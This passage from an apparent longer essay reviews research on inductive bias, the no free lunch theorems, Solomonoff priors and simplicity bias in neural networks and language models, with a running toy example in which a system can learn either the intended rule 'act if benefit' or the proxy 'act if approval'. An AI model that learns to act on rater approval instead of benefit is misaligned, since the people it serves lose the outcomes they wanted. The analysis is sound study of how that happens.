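Goldblum and colleagues used this kind of bound to test whether a learner's bias carries over between domains. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Neighboring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the network's design for photographs was useless or worse. The network still predicted well on new rows, and the bound accounted for most of that performance. They also report that language models have a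 bias toward simple sequences. These results are evidence against the idea that every domain needs its own learner, although they don't show that a tailored design has no extra benefit.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases a model needs. This goes a little too far, because Wolpert is still right that a non-uniform world does not by itself favor any particular learner. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues matter because they identify a specific regularity, compressibility, rather than just non-uniformity. Their evidence comes from datasets that somebody thought worth collecting, and people rarely collect data they expect to be patternless. It therefore describes the problems people pose rather than all the problems the world contains, which makes it more useful for judging a practical learner.

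Compressible labels show that some short rule fits, but they do not break the tie between "act if B" and "act if A".

### A universal preference for short descriptions

Lattimore and Hutter argue that one bias could serve for every interesting problem. They propose replacing the uniform prior with one based on the work of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. It gives a string of labels x the weight

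M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is roughly the chance that a computer running a program written by coin flips would print output that starts with x. A string that a short program can print gets a large weight. Lattimore and Hutter call the bias universal because it favors structure in general, not one class of structured problems over another.

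Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior, suitably rescaled, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 on unseen inputs. Their proof assumes that only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen while the total number of inputs grows very large. If all the training labels are "yes", the learner predicts "yes" for the rest. The rule "always yes" has such a short program that it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are. Programs for the rules that differ from it only on the few unseen inputs must include where they differ, so the share of those rules shrinks toward zero. The learner therefore beats guessing in this one case and can at least match it in all others. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

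They get better performance from a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits its training labels, but only with well-chosen training data. Take the sixteen inputs made of four bits, and let the correct label be the first bit. If the training set consists of the eight inputs that start with 0, every label in it is 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. A training set picked by coin flips would very likely lead to the right rule. (With so few inputs the choice of programming language could change which rule is simplest, but this matters less in larger problems.)

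The three-feature system has the same problem. If someone had picked its four training inputs at random from the eight possible inputs, the chance of getting only cases where benefit and approval agree would have been 1 in 70. In the example, the training set contained only those cases because the raters never saw any other kind.

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorems. Lattimore and Hutter state this assumption openly and defend it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The dispute is therefore over whether that principle justifies the prior, not over the mathematics.

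Wolpert's position is the stronger one, at least for small problems. Description length depends on the language, and two general-purpose languages are guaranteed to agree on it only up to a constant. In the tiny language from the first section, "act if A" and "act if B" both took 3 bits. If we instead give "act if A" the one-bit code 0 and put a 1 in front of every other description, "act if B" takes 4 bits, and the prior favors "act if A", the proxy, by 8 to 1. The idea of simplicity alone doesn't rule out this language. The constant matters much less for large amounts of data from a strongly patterned source, so the proposal is more persuasive there.

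It also has a practical drawback, since no program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. His method escapes Putnam's argument because it is uncomputable, so the sequence that defeats it need not be computable. But any program that approximates the method is computable, so some computable sequence defeats that program.

### Learners that take a model as input

If every prior needs a justification, the search for justifications might never end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond by questioning how the no free lunch theorems define a learning algorithm. The theorems treat it as "data-only", a fixed mapping from training data to a rule. Many standard methods are better described as "model-dependent". Their output is defined only when they are given both the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules or a prior that expresses the user's assumptions.

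Empirical risk minimization needs a class of rules, and Bayesian learning needs a prior. A user whose prior expresses real beliefs has to regard the resulting predictions as the best available, since those beliefs imply that they have the lowest expected error. Many practitioners choose a prior partly for convenience, so they have a weaker guarantee. If the model contains the truth and the prior is suitable, the error approaches the best achievable as data accumulates.

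This kind of justification is relative to the model. It supports the claim "if the model is good, this method will do well with it", which is enough to prefer minimizing training errors to maximizing them without any belief about the universe as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a logical error in Hume's argument. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, since a doctor and an astronomer can rely on different assumptions.

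One objection is that minimizing training errors already assumes, whatever the model, that the evidence is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but they treat this assumption as part of the learning problem, which specifies that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution. They also accept that the model still needs a justification. Defending it leads back to earlier inferences, which soon lie outside machine learning, and eventually to Hume's problem of induction.

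In the three-feature system, limiting the candidate rules can resolve an ambiguity that the data leaves open. If a designer gives the learner only "act if B" and "act if S", the learner picks the intended rule, "act if B", because it fits all four training cases and "act if S" fits only two. If the designer adds "act if A", it ties with "act if B" again. The designer's reason for leaving approval out would have to come from somewhere other than the training labels.

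A neural network has no such list to edit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in deep learning it is contentious where the method ends and the model begins, so justifying the method is no longer mainly about justifying a clearly stated choice. A language model's assumptions are spread over its architecture, its pretraining text and the way training adjusts it, and researchers have to find out by experiment what those assumptions favor.

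### What an explanation of generalization has to include

An explanation of why a learner generalizes has to identify how its bias matches the problems it will face. This requirement follows from the inner product formula, so it does not depend on a uniform prior. Goldblum and colleagues meet it for their tabular data by pointing out that the network favors labels with short descriptions and that the actual labels have short descriptions.

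The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions is only half of such an explanation, because it leaves out the problems. Claiming that human values are simple is also incomplete, since it doesn't describe the learner, which may measure simplicity differently. For the three-feature system, the problems also have to include cases where benefit and approval differ.

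## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Neural networks tend toward simple functions by several measures, and part of this simplicity bias exists before training. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from a network's design and how much from the training method. Most of the direct evidence comes from networks far smaller than modern language models.

### From parameters to functions

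A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing between the network's units. Each setting of the parameters determines an output for every possible input, so it defines a function. Researchers call the mapping from settings to functions the parameter–function map. Many settings give the same function, since a small change in one weight often changes none of the labels the network assigns. If some functions come from far more settings than others, random parameters will produce them more often. The probability P(f) that random parameters produce the function f is therefore a prior over functions.

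A network with a single unit is enough to show this for the three-feature system. Code each feature as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and let the system act if

w_B × B + w_A × A + w_S × S > 0.

If the three weights are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, then half the time one weight is larger in size than the other two combined, and its feature alone decides the output. Otherwise the output follows a majority vote, with negative weights reversing their features' votes. The first case covers six rules ("act if present" and "act if absent" for each feature), each with probability 1/12. The second covers eight rules, each with probability 1/16. The other 242 rules never occur because the single unit can't express them, although larger networks can. Under a uniform prior, every rule would have probability 1/256.

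If we keep only the draws that fit the four training cases, four rules remain. "Act if B" and "act if A" each have probability 2/7, and two majority votes, in which S settles any disagreement between B and A, each have probability 3/14. The map has eliminated twelve of the sixteen rules that fit the data, but the intended rule and the proxy are still equally likely because the unit treats B and A the same way.

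### A hundred million random networks

For larger networks, researchers use sampling instead of exact calculation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a network with seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and this network can express all of them. They drew its parameters from a bell curve 10^8 times and recorded the resulting functions. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of getting any function twice would be below 1 in 10^22 if all functions were equally likely.

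These common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Mingard and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, with one bit for each input in a fixed order. (For the three-feature system, "act if B" would be 00001111 and "act if A" would be 00110011.) They then applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on how many new patterns turn up as one reads the string from left to right. A repetitive string has a low score and a patternless one a high score. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K:

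P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. Other complexity measures gave similar results.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already reported this pattern in 2018. But they had no good way to change the strength of the bias, so some other property of their networks might have explained why the networks generalized. The journal version of the later study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), emphasizes that it overcomes this weakness.

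How much the spread of the random weights affects the simplicity bias depends on the type of unit. It has little effect with the ReLU units used in the 2018 work, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive signals on unchanged. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh units, which squeeze every signal into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights have a large spread, a tanh network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 therefore weakened the simplicity bias without changing the architecture.

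Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function in the chaotic network. But complex functions are so numerous that they outweighed this bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If the probability of each one falls like 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this with a standard deviation of 1. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 are, taken together, about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

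Next, they trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. When the target was simple, the chaotic network made many more test errors than the ordinary one. It typically found a function more complex than the target, while the function the ordinary network found most often was simpler. For very complex targets, both networks did badly. A learner that picked at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target. As Mingard and colleagues point out, all three learners perform equally well on average over all 2^128 targets.

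They could also predict the complexity of the functions that training would find, using only the prior and the target:

P(K | training set) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε)^m.

Here P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the average error rate of the few best functions at that complexity. The last factor is the chance that such a function fits the training set by luck. For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks, for both versions and for training sets of various sizes. In this small system, training behaved much like drawing random parameters and keeping those that fit the training set.

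Mingard and colleagues looked for the same effects in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They measured complexity by estimating how densely a network's decision boundaries, the places where its label changes, lie around the images. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution again gave more complex functions before training and more test errors afterward. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the claim that the same principle explains both cases rests on the similarity of the results.

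### Simple sequences in language models

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences, so researchers can test whether it favors simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models from 2020, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions. The expressions combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The researchers defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it, and cut all sequences to 30 digits to make the probabilities comparable.

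The average probability that GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of human text, in which simple number patterns are common, so we can't tell from this result how much of the trained model's bias came from its architecture.

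To separate the two, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences with untrained, randomly initialized GPT-2 models. Each sequence had ten tokens of two possible kinds, and they measured its complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. A sequence of identical tokens has complexity 1, and an alternating one has complexity 2. In a million samples, each from a newly initialized model, simple sequences were again exponentially more common. An untrained model could also complete simple sequences better than chance, but its average accuracy over all 1,024 possible sequences was exactly one half, as the no free lunch theorem requires.

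A second test compared the complexity of sequences from untrained and trained models. For sequences of 100 tokens, the average complexity was 98.36 under a uniform distribution, about 98.00 for untrained GPT-2 models of three sizes, and between 46 and 61 for trained models, with the larger ones at the lower end. With 100,000 samples from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is certainly not due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. The two tests don't conflict, because a model can strongly prefer a few extremely simple sequences without much change in its average. Together, they suggest that most of the simplicity in a trained model's typical output comes from what it has learned.

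### Does the bias come from the architecture?

If the parameter–function map is the main source of the bias, the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, should matter little. The standard optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly uses a small batch of examples to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, then takes a small step in that direction.

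In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested the idea without gradient descent. They searched for random weights that happened to fit the training examples, and the resulting networks also predicted new examples well. Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that good solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones that fit the same data, so random sampling rarely finds the bad ones. Teney and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift* (2024), report that the result holds with a different formula for scoring errors, but not with an architecture designed to have no simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues also attribute generalization largely to architecture, with at most a small contribution from the optimizer's randomness.

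Later experiments gave mixed results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Peleg and Hein in which random search did worse than gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang's result to details of initialization and scoring. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues supported the hypothesis again. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues many more, so Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between.

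Drawing random weights until some got 600 labels right would take far too long, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. To make the count possible, they restricted every weight to one of two values. The method is a random walk through the settings, steered away from combinations it has already visited often. The strength of the steering needed to visit all combinations equally often shows how common each one is. The longest run took more than three weeks.

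This table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of their basic network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. Both tasks have ten categories, so guessing would score 10 percent. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training examples.

| Training examples | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
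|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data accumulates. Gradient descent's advantage in accuracy did shrink in most of their comparisons, but not all. Part of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both approach 100 percent must also approach each other. The trend is less consistent when measured by errors. On the digits, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The architecture alone takes a network far above chance, but gradient descent still improved accuracy considerably in these experiments.

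### Does it come from the optimizer?

There is also direct evidence that gradient descent itself has a simplicity bias, because it tends to learn simple functions first. The clearest case is a two-layer linear network, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs. The relation such a network has to learn splits into independent components, and gradient descent starting from small weights learns them in order from strongest to weakest. A function is simple here if it has low rank, meaning that it uses few components. The network ends up with a low-rank function if training stops early or if a few components are enough to explain the data.

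Muon, a newer optimizer that trains networks faster, lacks this simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains why. Muon rescales each update so that every direction in it has the same size. In a simplified version that can be analyzed exactly, all components therefore grow at the same rate from the start. Muon avoids the long plateaus that gradient descent goes through before learning each new component, but it also doesn't pass through the simpler solutions on the way.

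In one of their experiments, a small linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, and had to learn the same mapping of four items for every pairing. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent and the simplified Muon both fit these perfectly, but only gradient descent produced a network that handled the other 35. That network's hidden layer had a rank of about four, matching the number of items, while the rank of the Muon-trained network's hidden layer was much higher.

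In the second experiment, a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but it could not when trained with Muon. Both runs used the same architecture and data, so the optimizer must have made the difference.

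Muon does worst on tasks like these, which reward a shared, simple solution. It can do better on other data. On digit images with an added pixel that indicated the label, which optimizer did better depended on the pixel's brightness. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether any of this holds at large scale, where plain gradient descent is too unstable to use. Plain gradient descent has the best-documented simplicity bias, but developers of large language models generally use Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, or more recently Muon, which was used to train DeepSeek-V4.

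### Do trained networks forget where they started?

The prior of a random network affects the final result only if training preserves it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by starting image networks with random weights of 25 sizes, from very small to very large, and training them identically. If the trained networks differ in accuracy, their initialization still affects them.

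With plain gradient descent in small steps, the networks' test accuracy depended heavily on the size of their starting weights. All of them got more than 99.5 percent of the training images right, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 percent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam and Muon, the range was only about four percentage points. A standard recipe eliminated the gap and had the best test accuracy, 94.2 percent. It combined gradient descent in larger steps with momentum, altered copies of the training images, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

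A network with two weights, a and b, shows how the initial weights can affect the final ones. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a × b and has to learn to multiply by 1. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant. If both weights start positive and equal, they end at 1 and 1. If they start positive with a² − b² = 3.75, they end at 2 and 0.5, and more training will not change this. Weight decay does remove the difference over time. Both endpoints compute the same function here, but in a large network different endpoints can give different predictions on new inputs.

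Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from the training process, not from the parameter–function map at initialization. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because they varied the size of the starting weights and measured accuracy, not the complexity of the learned functions. All the networks in a comparison also had the same architecture. If that architecture favors simple functions whatever the size of the starting weights, a good training recipe would erase the differences between starting points without removing the architecture's bias.

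The results of Das and colleagues affect how to interpret the control experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who trained their image networks by gradient descent in steps as small as those in the Das test and stopped as soon as the networks had fit the training data. Initialization has the strongest effect under this kind of training. A weaker prior might do much less damage with modern training methods, although the two studies used different kinds of networks and nobody has made the direct comparison.

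Training may not erase every trace of initialization either. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained transformers. In one run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, a single token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for a tenth of the inputs. The choice of token is arbitrary, and with another random seed the most common prediction was a different one. A network that gives nearly the same answer to everything is simple in a sense, and this may help explain why untrained GPT-2 repeats itself. After training on web text, a model's internal responses still correlated with those of its own starting point. The correlation was weak, but consistently higher than for a model that had started from a different seed.

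Architecture and optimizer therefore both contribute to the simplicity bias of neural networks, and how much each contributes depends on the amount of data and the training recipe. The bias is not a single fixed quantity.

### How far the results reach

The studies also mean different things by simplicity, and some of them don't measure it at all.

| Study | What it measured | Largest system |
|---|---|---|
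| Mingard and colleagues | Lempel–Ziv complexity of a function's full table; density of decision boundaries for images | Ten layers, up to 200 units wide |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Length of the shortest arithmetic expression or repeating block | GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (trained); GPT-2 Large (untrained) |
| Pakman and colleagues | Test accuracy only | About 152,000 two-valued weights, 600 examples |
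| Dragutinović and colleagues | Rank and order of learning | Two-layer transformer |
| Das and colleagues | Test accuracy only | Image network with 110 layers |
| Li and colleagues | Frequency of the favorite token | 1.2 billion parameters (untrained) |

Only the GPT-3 experiment tested a large pretrained model, and GPT-3 is now several generations old. The experiment measured the probabilities GPT-3 assigns to number sequences, which doesn't show which rule a model would learn when several fit the same examples of behavior. The experiments on whole functions come closer to answering that question, but only for networks small enough that every input can be listed.

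Mingard and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases well beyond simplicity. In the 2025 version, they attribute it more specifically to biases that the optimizer introduces, but say that simplicity bias at initialization may still play an important role.

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network instead of random parameters, so the relevant prior is over the functions that fine-tuning can easily reach from there. None of these studies measured that prior. In the single-unit network, "act if B" and "act if A" were equally likely because random weights treat all features alike. A pretrained model might represent benefit and approval very differently, and one of them could be much easier for fine-tuning to use, but we can't find out which by sampling random networks.

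## Is a preference for simple functions a reason to expect correct generalization?

A preference for simple functions helps a learner generalize correctly if the correct function is simple by the learner's own measure and the new cases resemble the training cases. Both sides of a current dispute about simplicity roughly accept this, but they disagree about whether this preference explains generalization or only restates the assumption that the learner suits its problems.

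### Small classes and simple models

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that recent explanations of deep learning have changed what "simple" applies to. In classical learning theory, the word describes a whole class of rules. A class is simple if it has low capacity, which means roughly that its rules can fit few different labelings. Every rule in such a class probably has nearly the same error rate on new cases as in training.

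The theorem's guarantee does not depend on how simple the individual rules are. A class of 1,000 rules gets the same guarantee whether each rule takes one line to state or fills a huge patternless table. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite, because for any number of suitably placed points, each possible labeling has some value of α that fits it.

Neural networks don't fit this theory well. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fit the labels almost perfectly. Training can therefore reach a large class of rules, yet the same networks generalize well when the labels are correct. Label noise also limits what the theory can guarantee. If even the best possible rule gets 10 percent of labels wrong, a network that fits every training label still has an error rate of at least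 10 percent on new cases, so no theorem could guarantee a gap between training and test error of less than 10 percentage points.

According to recent explanations, training picks a simple rule from the many that fit the data perfectly, and simple rules generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that such simple rules generalize, and call this an explanatory gap. In the classical case, a theorem linked low capacity to generalization, and "simplicity" was a reasonable name for low capacity. Researchers now start from a property of a single rule, such as smoothness or a short description, and call that simplicity, which makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like an application of Occam's razor.

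Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that the classical theory is also incomplete, since the best rule in a small class may still be bad. They discuss several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they consider too strong a claim to accept in general. Another is to argue that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third is to look for regularities one domain at a time, as Batterman and Woodward do for photographs. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this last approach as a retreat from a general principle, but it has the advantage that researchers can test each claim.

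### Flexible models in a structured world

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) defends the view that they criticize. It recommends a very flexible model with a "soft" bias, which prefers some rules without excluding any. Its main example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can fit pure noise perfectly too. So the behavior that Zhang and colleagues found in neural networks also occurs in a model that is easy to analyze.

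Mingard and colleagues found evidence for the same recipe in their networks with seven yes/no inputs. They capped the complexity of the rules a learner could learn, and every learner did best when the cap equaled the complexity of the target. Raising the cap further made a learner with no preference among rules steadily worse, but it hardly affected the ordinary network, which rarely learned the complex rules that the higher cap allowed.

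Wilson also offers a theorem about individual rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and P(h) is the weight of h in a prior chosen before the data arrived. If the prior halves a rule's weight for each bit of its description, this becomes the description-length bound that Goldblum and colleagues used. With a bound of this kind, researchers have shown that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on a standard set of small photographs, with at least 95 percent probability.

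The theorem holds for any prior, however, including one that favors complicated rules. Suppose a rule needs 10,000 bits in some programming language, and the training set has 10,000 examples. With δ = 0.01 and the prior based on that language, the bound allows a gap of 59 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. A prior that gives this rule a weight of 1/2 reduces the gap to 1.6 points, though the rule is no simpler. The guarantee comes from giving the rule a high weight before seeing the data, and favoring short descriptions is only one way to do that.

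This supports the reply by Sterkenburg and colleagues that such bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are also short under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. But Wilson's position is stronger than they allow in one respect, because after training, researchers can check whether a short rule fits by measuring the network's training error and compressed size. These measurements don't explain why real data so often allows short rules.

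Neither Wilson nor Mingard claims that a preference for simplicity always helps. Wilson attributes its success partly to naturally occurring data being compressible, and says that researchers are only beginning to understand how a network's size affects its bias. Mingard and colleagues warn that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find. They also explain only why large networks generalize at all, not why one network that generalizes reasonably well does better than another. The choice between "act if B" and "act if A" is closer to the second question, since both rules are simple.

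### Simplicity depends on the language

In the three-feature system, the intended rule and the proxy are equally short only because the system describes its cases by benefit (B) and approval (A). Let D mean "A and B differ". Anyone who knows B and D can work out A, so the system could receive D in place of A without losing any information. It could also receive D in place of B. The eight cases and their correct labels would stay the same, but the rules would change length:

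| Features besides S | Intended rule | Proxy rule |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | act if B | act if A |
| B and D | act if B | act if B or D, but not both |
| A and D | act if A or D, but not both | act if A |

In the tiny language from the first section, a rule that names one feature takes 3 bits and any other rule takes 9. If the features are B, D and S, the intended rule starts with 64 times the weight of the proxy. After the four training labels, the intended rule has about 81 percent of the probability and the proxy has about 1 percent. If the features are A, D and S, the two percentages are reversed.

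The same thing happens in the single-unit network from the previous section. With inputs B, A and S, random weights that fit the training cases gave each of the two rules a probability of 2/7. Now replace A with D, which is absent in every training case. The weights fit the training labels only if

w_B > |w_D| + |w_S|.

B then outweighs the other two inputs in every case, so the network always learns the intended rule. If D replaces B instead, the network always learns the proxy, by the same calculation. A larger network could express both rules with either set of inputs, so the choice of inputs would not fully determine which rule it learns.

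Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a made-up color word for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. "Bleen" means the reverse. For someone whose basic words are grue and bleen, "green" is the complicated term, because defining it requires a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts that the choice of basic words could change a prediction about emeralds, but treats this as a "small-n effect" that matters less as learning problems become more complicated.

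The main support for this reply is the invariance theorem described earlier, which guarantees that description lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that the theorem offers little guidance for small samples, where the preferred rule may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes the standard view that enough data overrides the language's influence.

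That view depends on having data on which the competing rules disagree. Suppose a change of language shortens the proxy by 10 bits and doesn't change the length of the intended rule. The odds in favor of the proxy then rise by a factor of 1,024. One reliable label from a case in which benefit and approval differ would outweigh that increase, but no number of labels from cases in which they agree would.

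*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) offers another defense. A programmer can "cheat" by inventing a language in which one letter stands for a long, complicated string, but the extra length reappears when the program is translated into machine code. By this standard, a fair comparison of B, A and D would count the machine code needed to compute each from raw descriptions of the cases. This sensibly rules out contrived languages, but nobody has a program that computes whether an action benefits someone, and machine code is itself one choice of language among many.

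Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. For a neural network, this means simplicity depends on which features the network can easily compute and use. Researchers can investigate that by experiment but can't derive it from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity.

### Where another bias does better

Even with a fixed measure of simplicity, the best degree of simplicity varies from task to task. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) give an example from medicine in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* If most new drugs do nothing, it is sensible to assume at first that an untested drug has no effect. But aspirin has well-known effects on the body, so the equally simple assumption that it has no side effects is a poor one.

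Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such differences in neural networks. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its incoming signal. The usual choice, ReLU, tends to produce simple functions. They replaced it with a curve that had about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on data held back from that training. They then estimated each network's complexity by measuring how much its output varied along straight lines between training inputs.

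For sorting images into categories, the search found little improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to one already in wide use. But when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, the new curves improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tables of real-world data, the new curves closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees, although a simple function was still best for some tables. Complexity did not fully explain accuracy, since networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy on one set of images.

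*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar method to transformers. On small algorithmic tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, the adapted networks learned up to three times as fast as standard ones, and on some tasks they also made fewer errors on new examples. But a design adapted to one task rarely helped with another, and many did worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary language and code, the improvements were small but carried over much better. Standard transformers therefore seem to have a bias that suits language reasonably well but isn't the best for every task.

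*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parity tasks, where the correct label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. With 16 bits, both kinds of network learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs. Their biases clearly helped, because a vast number of other rules fit the same examples.

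With harder rules and noisier labels, transformers were better at ignoring wrong labels, while plain networks made better use of extra data to learn complex rules. In one test, the inputs contained five easy clues that were each right 60 percent of the time and one complex clue that was always right. When the complex clue was long enough, the transformer failed to learn it even with unlimited fresh examples. Paren attributes this to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

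### When new cases differ from training

A learner can also do almost as well as possible on its training distribution and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the correct rule for the three-feature system were "act only if B, A and S all hold", that all eight cases were equally common, and that the training data recorded each feature wrongly a quarter of the time. On these records, the correct rule would make errors in 14.5 percent of cases, and "never act" would do better, with errors in 12.5 percent. With accurate records, "never act" would still be wrong in 12.5 percent of cases, while the correct rule would make no errors.

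In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, but kept the labels of the original inputs. For 3,200 randomly chosen rules, each depending on a few bits, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy inputs but generally failed on clean inputs, except when the best rule for noisy inputs was nearly the same as the correct rule.

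The simpler rule was often also more accurate on noisy data, so any good learner might have chosen it. To test the simplicity bias separately, Peters and colleagues built a task in which the correct rule and a much simpler one were almost equally accurate on noisy inputs. The transformers learned the simpler rule. They could learn the correct rule when the researchers added a reward for sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when a single input bit flips. This worked only for a narrow range of reward strengths. The noise rates in these experiments may also be higher than in natural data.

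Standard guarantees don't cover distribution shift. Like the classical guarantees, Wilson's theorem requires training and test cases to come from the same distribution, and Mingard and colleagues test their networks under the same condition. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this condition a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but the two sides don't disagree about it, so settling their dispute would not show how a system behaves when the distribution changes.

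A guarantee can carry over if the shift is limited. If no kind of case is more than r times as common after training as during training, a rule's error rate can grow by a factor of at most r. For example, suppose a theorem limits the error rate to 1 percent, and benefit and approval differ in 1 percent of training cases. A rule can get all of those cases wrong and still be within the limit. If such cases later make up half of all cases, r is 50 and the rule's error rate can reach 50 percent. In the three-feature system, such cases never occur in training, so there is no finite r and the guarantee gives no limit on the error rate after training.

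A learner's bias still determines what it does in the new cases, and researchers can sometimes adjust the bias to suit those cases. In the 2026 study by Teney and colleagues, standard transformers that had learned to copy sequences of up to 10 items failed completely on longer ones. The researchers took a variant that handles longer sequences somewhat better, trained its weights on sequences of up to 10 items, and adapted its design using sequences of up to 15. The new design improved accuracy on sequences of 16 to 20 items but did not solve the problem. To find a better bias, the researchers needed examples longer than those used to train the weights.

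## When does a preference for simplicity select the wrong rule?

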